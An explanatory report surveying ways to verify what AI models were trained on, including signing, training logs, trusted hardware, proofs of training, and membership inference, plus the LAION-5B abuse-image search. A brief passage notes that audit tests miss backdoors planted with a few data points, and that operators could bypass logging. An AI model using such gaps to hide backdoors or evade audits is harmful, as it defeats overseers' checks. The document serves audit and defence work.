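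Long-lived signing keys are a weak point, because a thief can keep using a stolen key until somebody notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models without them. When training ends, the training software identifies itself to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the log. Users who download the model can check it against these log entries, even after the certificate has expired. The developer can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

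Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the finished tool in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Companies already use its format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so customers can check that nobody altered it on its way to them, but they learn nothing about its training.

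*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a real case of insider sabotage, by an intern who targeted internal models at ByteDance. It proposes that users check a model every time they load it, which is slow with ordinary methods. Hashing GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a general-purpose processor. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours. The *Sentry* prototype hashes on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, and was up to 269 times faster for models.

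CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("this model came from this process and these inputs") and other properties ("this model got this score on this test"). Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A". A signed claim can be false, and the customer's only remedy under the scheme is to stop trusting A. Even a false claim is useful to an auditor, because A can't plausibly deny having made it.

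The existing tools are weakest on data. Tan and colleagues observe that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook data lineage. Sigstore listed signed datasets and trusted records of training among its future steps when it launched its model-signing tool.

### Recording every step, or every example

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends signing from the finished model to the steps that led to it. Its software runs alongside the training system, hashes the inputs and outputs of each step, and signs a record containing those hashes and the hash of the previous step's record. For the hiring tool, the record of run 14 would contain the hash of the labelling record. If someone later replaced the labelling record, its hash would no longer match the one in the record of run 14.

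Atlas stores these records in an adapted version of Rekor. The Atlas team at Intel Labs tested a prototype by fine-tuning two kinds of language model, and preliminary results showed that training took less than 8% longer. The prototype did not cover what happens on GPUs.

FG-Trac, the system Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, records much more detail. It logs when the training software used each example and scores how far that example pushed the model towards or away from particular predictions. It puts the logs in a Merkle tree and the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A participant in a medical study could look up when the model last trained on her scan and check that nobody had changed the entry since.

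In a test with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures, one pass through the data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, and the logs for 100 passes came to about 1.2 gigabytes. On two sets of brain scans, with a more complicated model, passes took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. The scores require the most computation, because scoring every example at one checkpoint takes roughly as much as another pass through the data. A large language model may be trained on most of its text only once, so its developer would probably find the logs practical but not the scores.

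Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass the logging before the root goes on the blockchain. An engineer could switch the logging off for an hour, train on pirated books and switch it back on, and every hash would still match. They suggest protected hardware as a remedy.

### Evidence from the processor

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign evidence of what code it ran. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change the TEE's memory. When somebody loads a program into the TEE, the processor hashes the program, which is called *measurement*, and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An auditor who has the hash of a training program with built-in logging can then check that this program ran, and not a copy with the logging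 removed.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer, and the TEE can provide evidence only about work done inside it. If a developer trained a model on pirated books using ordinary machines and then fine-tuned it in a TEE, the evidence would be accurate but would cover only the fine-tuning.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further problem with large training sets. A dataset of several hundred gigabytes does not fit in the TEE's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk and the training program fetches records as it needs them. If the program hashed the whole dataset before training, whoever controls the disk could swap records after the hashing. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training.

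Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. So two runs on identical data would produce different hashes, and neither would match the hash an auditor had on file.

PAL\*M uses an *incremental multiset hash*, which does not depend on the order. It turns each record into a large number, multiplies all the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime *q*:

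H = h(r₁) × h(r₂) × … × h(rₙ) mod *q*

Suppose three records turn into 3, 5 and 7, and *q* is 11. The product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the records come in. If somebody swaps the second record for one that turns into 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The program needs to store only the running result, however large the dataset is. PAL\*M's real prime has 2,048 bits, which makes it infeasible to find a different set of records with the same result.

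Ignoring the order, though, would let the host machine supply record 7 when the program asks for record 2, and supply record 2 later. The host would then control the order of training, which can affect how fairly the model treats different groups. PAL\*M prevents this by attaching the requested position to each record before hashing it. Record 7 in position 2 then produces a different number from record 7 in position 7, so the final result no longer matches.

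### PAL\*M in operation

The prototype runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete operating system inside a TEE, using Intel's TDX technology and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. A fine-tuning job would go as follows:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts, and the GPU supplies signed evidence of its own configuration.
2. Somebody requests the job and includes a fresh number, so that nobody can pass off an old result as a new one.
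3. The program hashes the model, data and settings as it loads them, does the fine-tuning and hashes the new model.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the fresh number and these hashes into a report, which Intel's software signs.
5. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the data's hash with one from a source she trusts.

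An outsider never needs to see the data or the model. She can link the reports into a chain from data preparation to a particular answer by matching the hash of one job's output to the hash of the next job's input.

The researchers timed a range of jobs with and without PAL\*M. These figures are for datasets that stay on disk:

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
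| Computing statistics on BookCorpus, a collection of books | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus for training | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

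Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the job, so it takes up a small share of the time in training and a large share in simple data processing. However, a developer has to prepare a dataset only once and can reuse the evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. Their percentages are smaller than those in the table because they divide the extra time by the total that includes it. Even by that method, the overhead for the chat session is 11.4%.

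They also checked the protocol (the sequence of messages between the parties) with the Tamarin Prover, a program which analyses a mathematical model of it for possible attacks. The attacker in the model controls the host machine and the network. Tamarin verified that the auditor accepts a report only if it comes from a genuine TEE running the expected software, that the hashes match the actual inputs and outputs, and that keys and private outputs stay secret. This check covers the design, but not the prototype's code or the chips. The model also treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single unit, so it does not test whether somebody could swap the GPU partway through.

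People with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its trusted execution environment (TEE), and a developer that owns its data centre has that access.

### The cost of confidential GPUs

All the times in the table come from a machine already running in confidential mode, so the slowdown from that mode comes on top of any slowdown the table shows. It matters most when several GPUs train one model, because they constantly exchange updates and have to encrypt everything they send.

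Early estimates suggested that confidential training would be much slower than ordinary training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that confidential training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. That model's GPUs exchanged updates in 142 batches per step, each of which had to be encrypted and checked. Using fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to about 3 times. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own software.

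In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured actual training in confidential mode on eight newer B200 GPUs. Training steps took 11% longer for one model of about 40 billion weights and 13% longer for another. The second model's slowdown rose to 24% with a more compact number format that developers use to speed up training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in low figures, but they compared runs on the same machine that differed only in whether confidential mode was on. Their result is probably the better guide to current hardware.

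A 10 to 13% slowdown would add nine to twelve days to a 90-day training run. But the largest runs use thousands of such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. Confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between network and GPU that large clusters rely on, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processor. PAL\*M's designers also left training across several machines to future work, so nobody can yet tell from these measurements how much confidential training would slow the largest runs.

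### TEEs in products

Atlas, FG-Trac and PAL\*M are research prototypes. Google has combined TEEs with a public log in working products, though for a different purpose. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how the company learns which new words people type on Gboard, its phone keyboard.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that, in this technique, each phone encrypts its data and specifies which processing steps may use it. A key service, itself running in a TEE, releases the decryption keys only to those steps. The phone can check that the key service runs the published code listed in Rekor, so users don't have to rely on Google's account of what happens to their data.

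Google also uses attested hardware in Private AI Compute, which runs AI models on users' private data in its data centres. In both cases the evidence is about how Google handles users' data, so an outsider could not use it to find out what Google trained its models on.

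## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

Most developers train on machines they control, outside any TEE, so they have no hardware attestation of what went into their models. A developer that says it trained a model only on licensed text can support the claim with a *training transcript*, which contains the data in training order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints of one training run. If the developer hashed these files and published the root at the time, an auditor can check that nobody has changed them since. But the transcript could have been false from the start, for example if it omitted a folder of pirated novels used in training.

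Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a *proof-of-training-data* as a procedure that lets an auditor, with high probability, accept a true training transcript and reject one that lists other data. They assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to go undetected, so the auditor needs a good chance of detecting a lie, not certainty.

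The idea grew out of *proof-of-learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The person who trained the model shows the checkpoints, and an auditor repeats parts of the training to confirm that they did the work. Proof-of-learning only has to withstand forgeries that cost less than training a model, because a thief gains nothing from a more expensive one. But a developer that is hiding illegal data might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the model.

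### Why not repeat the whole run?

The obvious way to check a training transcript is to train the model again from it and compare the weights, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

If an auditor repeated the training on a different type of GPU, the weights wouldn't match. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so tiny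 differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same software and random seed on three types of NVIDIA GPU and got three different models.

An auditor therefore has to limit herself to parts of the run and allow for small differences.

### Retraining chosen segments

The checkpoints divide a run into segments. The auditor can load one checkpoint, train on the data that the transcript lists for the next segment, and see whether she arrives near the developer's next checkpoint. Call the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the auditor's result Ŵᵢ. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

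error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The top line is how far apart the two results are, and the bottom line is the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. If they ended 6 apart, it is 0.6, and the developer probably trained on something else. The division is necessary because weights travel further in some segments than in others, so a gap of 0.5 means little on its own.

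The auditor also has to choose a threshold. If it is too strict, she will mistake honest developers' rounding errors for lies, and if it is too loose, she will miss small changes to the data.

Retraining a segment takes as much computation as training it the first time, so she can retrain only a few. Choi and colleagues therefore look for tests that need less computation, which she can run on every segment to decide which ones to retrain.

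### What a model has just read

A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the memorisation score compares the loss on one item, *d*, with the loss on validation items, which are similar texts that the developer held out of training:

M(d, W) = average loss on validation items − loss on d

An article's score at a checkpoint is the average validation loss minus the loss on that article, so losses of 3.20 and 3.05 give a score of 0.15. Choi and colleagues found that the average score for a training segment's data peaks at the first checkpoint after that segment and then fades. The auditor can sample a few items from each segment and check that their scores jump at that checkpoint. If the developer invented a checkpoint or joined the records of two separate runs, the scores stop following this pattern at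 that point.

She can also estimate how much of the listed data the developer skipped. It might skip data to exaggerate how much training it did, or to make room for data it isn't declaring. Skipped items behave like validation items, so about 10% of them should have a jump as small as those in the bottom 10% of validation items. If only 2% of all the listed items have a jump that small, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the list.

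There is a further problem, which is that a developer could work backwards. It could look for starting weights, or an arrangement of innocent-looking data, that would lead to the model it already has. Choi and colleagues deal with this by taking both choices away from the developer. Before training, it hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a number *r* and hashes the result to get a random seed *s*:

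s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer may choose *r*, so that it can train several times on the same data. A public program then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one comma in the data produces a new seed and a completely different order, and that order would no longer match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. The argument that nobody can get round this is informal, and Choi and colleagues describe their whole set of tests as an opening proposal.

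### The GPT-2 experiment

They tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps divided the training into 18 segments. They then simulated several types of false transcript and tried to detect them using only 1% of the data.

The tests require the loss on four such samples for each segment, and computing the loss on an item takes about a third as much compute as training on it. This adds up to 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or 1.3% of the training compute. Retraining adds another 5.6% of the original compute per segment.

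The memorisation scores exposed invented checkpoints and separate training runs joined together. The test for skipped data could tell honest segments from ones in which the developer had left out as little as 5% of the data. The scores couldn't detect added data, because an auditor can't test a text she doesn't know about. But when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment, the weights moved unusually far during it, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

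Published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights showed the same memorisation pattern, more clearly in the larger models. The pattern seems to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Srivastava and colleagues object that the method relies on this temporary memorisation, which may not always occur.

The tests miss small additions of data. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. This gap is serious because a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few data points, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*. The tests also miss small direct edits to the weights.

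The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer needs the complete dataset to compute the seed, and in reinforcement learning the model generates the data as it trains. This limitation probably matters more now than in 2023. The K2 team, for example, relied on reinforcement learning for all five of its specialist models.

### The odds of picking the right segment

If no segment looks suspicious, the auditor has to choose at random which ones to check. Suppose a run has many hundreds of segments and 10% of them are false. The chance that 20 checks all miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so she finds at least one false segment about 88% of the time, using a small fraction of the run's compute.

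If only one of the 18 segments is false, an auditor who checks three has a one in six chance of finding it, and the checks take a sixth of the run's computation. With a single false segment, the chance of finding it always equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, so sampling gives her no advantage. A single false segment can also hide a lot of data. In the GPT-2 run, each segment had about 490 million tokens, enough for several thousand novels.

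*ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether auditors of outsourced fine-tuning can better choose which training intervals to check if they use sealed rankings based on loss and on how far the weights moved. Such an audit would still find a false interval only with some probability.

### The verification game

Srivastava and colleagues consider a different case, in which a client pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company added data or stopped training early. The client can ask an auditor to repeat the training in full. This is expensive, but it is only needed when the client suspects something.

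The auditor's run has to match the trainer's exactly, even on another type of GPU. Both sides therefore calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after each layer of the network. This removes most differences, but not those where a value falls close to a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU produced 2.4999 while the auditor's produced 2.5001, the trainer would get 2 and the auditor 3. So the trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies the logged choice, which makes the two runs agree to the last bit.

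Each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the company trained the model as agreed. If they don't, the *verification game* begins:

1. The two sides compare the hashes one level below the root and follow the branch on which they first differ.
2. They repeat this at each level, which halves the disputed part of the run every time. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough.
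3. They arrive at two neighbouring checkpoints, where they agree about the earlier one but not the later one.
4. A judge repeats only the training between those two and sees who is wrong.

The game protects the company as well, because an auditor can't simply announce that the training was faulty.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and by fine-tuning a 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The runs matched exactly on every pair of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights as in the original proof-of-learning. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but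 nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting.

The method works as long as at least one auditor is honest. That auditor sees the data and the weights, and repeats the whole training run.

### Runs that anyone can repeat

A developer can avoid the rounding log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn. A client gives the same job to two or more computing providers. If their results differ, the client narrows the dispute to one training step, then to one operation within it, such as a single matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation to settle the dispute takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client doesn't need a data centre.

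Fixing the order prevents the GPU from using its fastest methods. On one A100 GPU, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer than usual. Fine-tuning one with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. This version of RepOps worked only on single GPUs, which rules out large training runs.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended it to a cluster. In 2026 they released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, even an Apple laptop, by doing each GPU's share of the work in turn. This appears to be the largest complete pretraining run that outsiders can check step by step.

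Repeating training steps catches small additions that the statistical tests can miss. Even one undeclared sentence would change the weights slightly, so an auditor who repeated the step that used it would get a different hash.

Reproducible training was about five times slower than ordinary optimised training on the same machines, and hashing at every step cut the speed by another 22%. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

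Nobody can repeat the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues rely on many volunteers who each check some steps. If the volunteers check a random 1% of the steps and one step is false, they will miss it 99 times out of 100. RepOps is also proprietary, so the volunteers have to rely on software from the developer they are checking. *ReplayAudit* mentions another 2026 project, Hawkeye, which exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. Such work might eventually let auditors match a run without the developer having to slow it down.

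### Proofs that reveal nothing else

For all of these checks, the auditor has to see the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that a given training program, run on the dataset with a given fingerprint, produced the model with another given fingerprint. It works roughly as follows:

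1. The developer commits to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them, which serve the same purpose as hashes.
2. It rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers. Some functions are awkward to express this way, so it shows instead that each input and output appears as a pair in a public table.
3. It answers random questions about the equations. In many systems, it derives the questions from hashes of its own earlier messages, so that anyone can check the proof later.
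4. The auditor checks the answers against the fingerprints.

Random questions work because they are very likely to expose a false claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once. If a developer describes the wrong line and the auditor checks its height at a point chosen at random from a million, the auditor will miss the error at most one time in a million. The proofs use polynomials, whose curves can cross a few more times, but they also draw the point from a far larger set, with around 2²⁵⁴ points in some systems. The *sumcheck* protocol applies this idea to long sums, which make up most of matrix multiplication. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds of questions, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

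Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but some proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. To prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so it can run on one GPU only by handling the layers one at a time.

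Researchers began with small models. *zkDL* (2023) was presented as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. In 2024 a system called Kaizen proved training steps for a simplified version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 pictures. Later papers give about 15 minutes for the proof alone. At 22 minutes per batch, one pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 would take 48 days. Srivastava and colleagues' own method needed 6 seconds per batch, including the audit.

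*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can ask questions later. For example, an author could find out whether her novel is in the dataset without seeing the rest of it.

### The largest proofs so far

The largest models in this line of work have 13 billion weights, but researchers have proved only individual fine-tuning steps for them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *zkLoRA* on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. Proving one step on a single text took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking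 the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on its 48,000 applications, one at a time. At 122 seconds each, the proofs for a single pass would take 68 days on one GPU, not counting the commitments. The vendor could use more GPUs, which might be worth the money for a legally sensitive product. A thousandfold overhead would be infeasible for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

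*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an auditor of training data wants. Its commitment covers the sources, preprocessing, licences and a quota for each source, so a developer could prove that it took no more than an agreed share of its examples from one publisher. Akgül, Borg and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step and combine the proofs for all steps into one certificate, which anyone can check in under 200 milliseconds. However, Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, which makes the speed hard to judge. A valid proof also doesn't show that the licence labels are true.

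In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) need much less computation because they prove how well the finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks. They don't prove how it was trained, despite the words "proof of training" in the title. The developer commits to the weights first, so it can't adapt the model to the texts. The amount of computation no longer depends on the length of the training run. The researchers estimate 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, but they timed the parts separately on artificial numbers, and no one has yet produced a whole proof this way for a real model. An auditor could use the method to measure the loss on a particular novel without seeing the weights. An unusually low loss would be statistical evidence, but not proof, that the model had trained on the novel.

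Even a full zero-knowledge proof of training, which hides the data and weights, reveals the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure is effectively written into the proof or the program that checks it. Many developers guard that procedure as closely as their data and weights.

### Scale, trust and secrecy

| Method | Largest model | What outsiders have to trust | What stays secret |
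|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests and retraining | Full training, 124 million weights | The auditor, and that the developer has found no way round the tests | Nothing from the auditor |
| Verification game | Fine-tuning, 117 million weights | That at least one auditor is honest | Nothing from the auditor |
| Exactly repeatable training | Full pretraining, 1.61 billion weights | That enough people check enough steps | Nothing, as everything is public |
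| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Single fine-tuning steps, 13 billion weights | The cryptography and the proof software | Data and weights, but not the procedure |

A developer with a trillion-weight model and valuable secrets can't use any of these methods as they stand. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) would keep its data private with much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, if outsiders trust the chip's manufacturer and the developer doesn't tamper with its own machines.

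To protect secrets, Choi and colleagues suggest running their tests on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. This is probably the most realistic option at that scale. The developer would give the auditor hashes of its data and weights in advance and supply the files only inside the cluster. The auditor could then retrain the segments she chose without taking anything away. The cluster would need hardware that can reproduce parts of the original run, and for the largest models hardly anyone but the developer has it.

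## What can outsiders find out without the developer's records?

All the methods in the last section need something from the developer, such as checkpoints, data or a proof. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books usually gets none of these. She can search public training datasets, test the finished model or, if it is one of the few with open training data, trace its outputs back to that data.

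### Searching a public dataset

The best-known search of this kind found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION compiled in 2022 from a public crawl of the web. The dataset lists about 5.8 billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption and a few scores, including an estimate of how likely the picture is to be explicit. It doesn't include the pictures themselves, so developers who want to train on them have to download them.

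People had suspected that some pictures in AI training data were illegal, but nobody had measured how many, partly because the law forbids searching for such images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory explained to Hendrix (2023) how his team measured the number without looking at any of the images.

The team took the entries that the dataset's own scores marked as most suspicious and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a *perceptual hash*, which, unlike an ordinary hash, barely changes when somebody resizes a picture. Two different pictures can have the same perceptual hash, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report such collisions in PhotoDNA in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The team therefore passed its matches to the Canadian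 Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them. It then searched for entries similar to the confirmed matches, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. It also compared the exact hashes in the dataset with an American database of known images, and ran a classifier to look for images that weren't in any database.

Thiel published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The rest were unconfirmed but not necessarily false alarms. The search missed some instances because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five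 times what the team found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from the press, and that it could have acted sooner if the researchers had told it about the problem, which they had known of for weeks or months.

To find the illegal entries, LAION compared its dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with further hashes from Thiel. This gave 2,236 matches, including the original 1,008. Deleting only these would have left a public list of their addresses, because the dataset's files were under version control. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious. In August 2024 it released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries.

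The real number may well be higher than 2,236, although LAION calls that figure an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. The figure covers only images that LAION's partners knew about by July 2024, and LAION matched exact hashes, which miss any copy that differs by a single pixel.

None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing such models where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but copies already downloaded still work.

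It is also unclear how much the illegal images affected what the models could do. The report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that they probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. The search established what was on the list, which outsiders could examine only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees.

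### Testing a closed model

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed it for classifiers, which behave slightly differently on examples they have trained on. For a language model, the usual clue is the loss. A low loss alone means little, because any model predicts a string of clichés well. The tester has to estimate what the loss would have been if the model had never seen the text, ideally with a *reference model* trained on similar data without it:

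evidence = reference model's loss on the text − suspect model's loss on the text

If the two losses are 2.93 and 2.90, the evidence is 0.03, and the tester has to decide whether a gap of that size is unusual. (The memorisation tests in the last section avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have.)

Researchers report two rates for a test of whether a model was trained on a text. The true-positive rate is the share of trained-on texts the test catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen texts it wrongly flags. An accuser needs a very low false-positive rate. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random trained-on text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

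Early tests of whether a model had trained on a text gave misleadingly good results because researchers compared old Wikipedia articles, which the models had trained on, with articles written after training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the old articles with other old articles that the model had never seen. A leading test still separated old from new with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the articles.

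To find out whether the problem was just that the tests were too crude, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, far more than any real accuser could afford, with up to 1 billion weights each. With ordinary training, in which the model sees each text once, the AUC never reached 0.7. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data had not been in the training data.

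### One document, seen once

The most carefully controlled experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the training data and the order in which it was used. They repeated the model's 50-billion-token middle stage of training exactly, except that they swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They picked each one at random from a pair of documents similar in length, source and difficulty. Ai2's original model, which was trained on neither document in any pair, served as the comparison.

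For documents inserted once, training lowered the loss by 0.022 per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The loss fell more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. The table shows the share of inserted documents that the tests detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What the tester has | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Only the suspect model | At most 1.6% |
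| A reference model trained from the published recipe | 3.7% |
| The exact twin | 3.8% |
| The exact twin, with scores adjusted for each document's noise | 8.8% |
| The same, with a separate threshold for each type of text | 31.4% |
| The exact twin, for research papers inserted eight times | 79% |

In a real case, the accuser does not have the twin. Results also varied by type of text. With a separate threshold for each type, even the unadjusted test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of full research papers.

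A test with a false-positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose a tester screens a million documents, of which 2,000 were in the training data. At a true-positive rate of 3.8%, she correctly flags 76 of them and wrongly flags 9,980 others.

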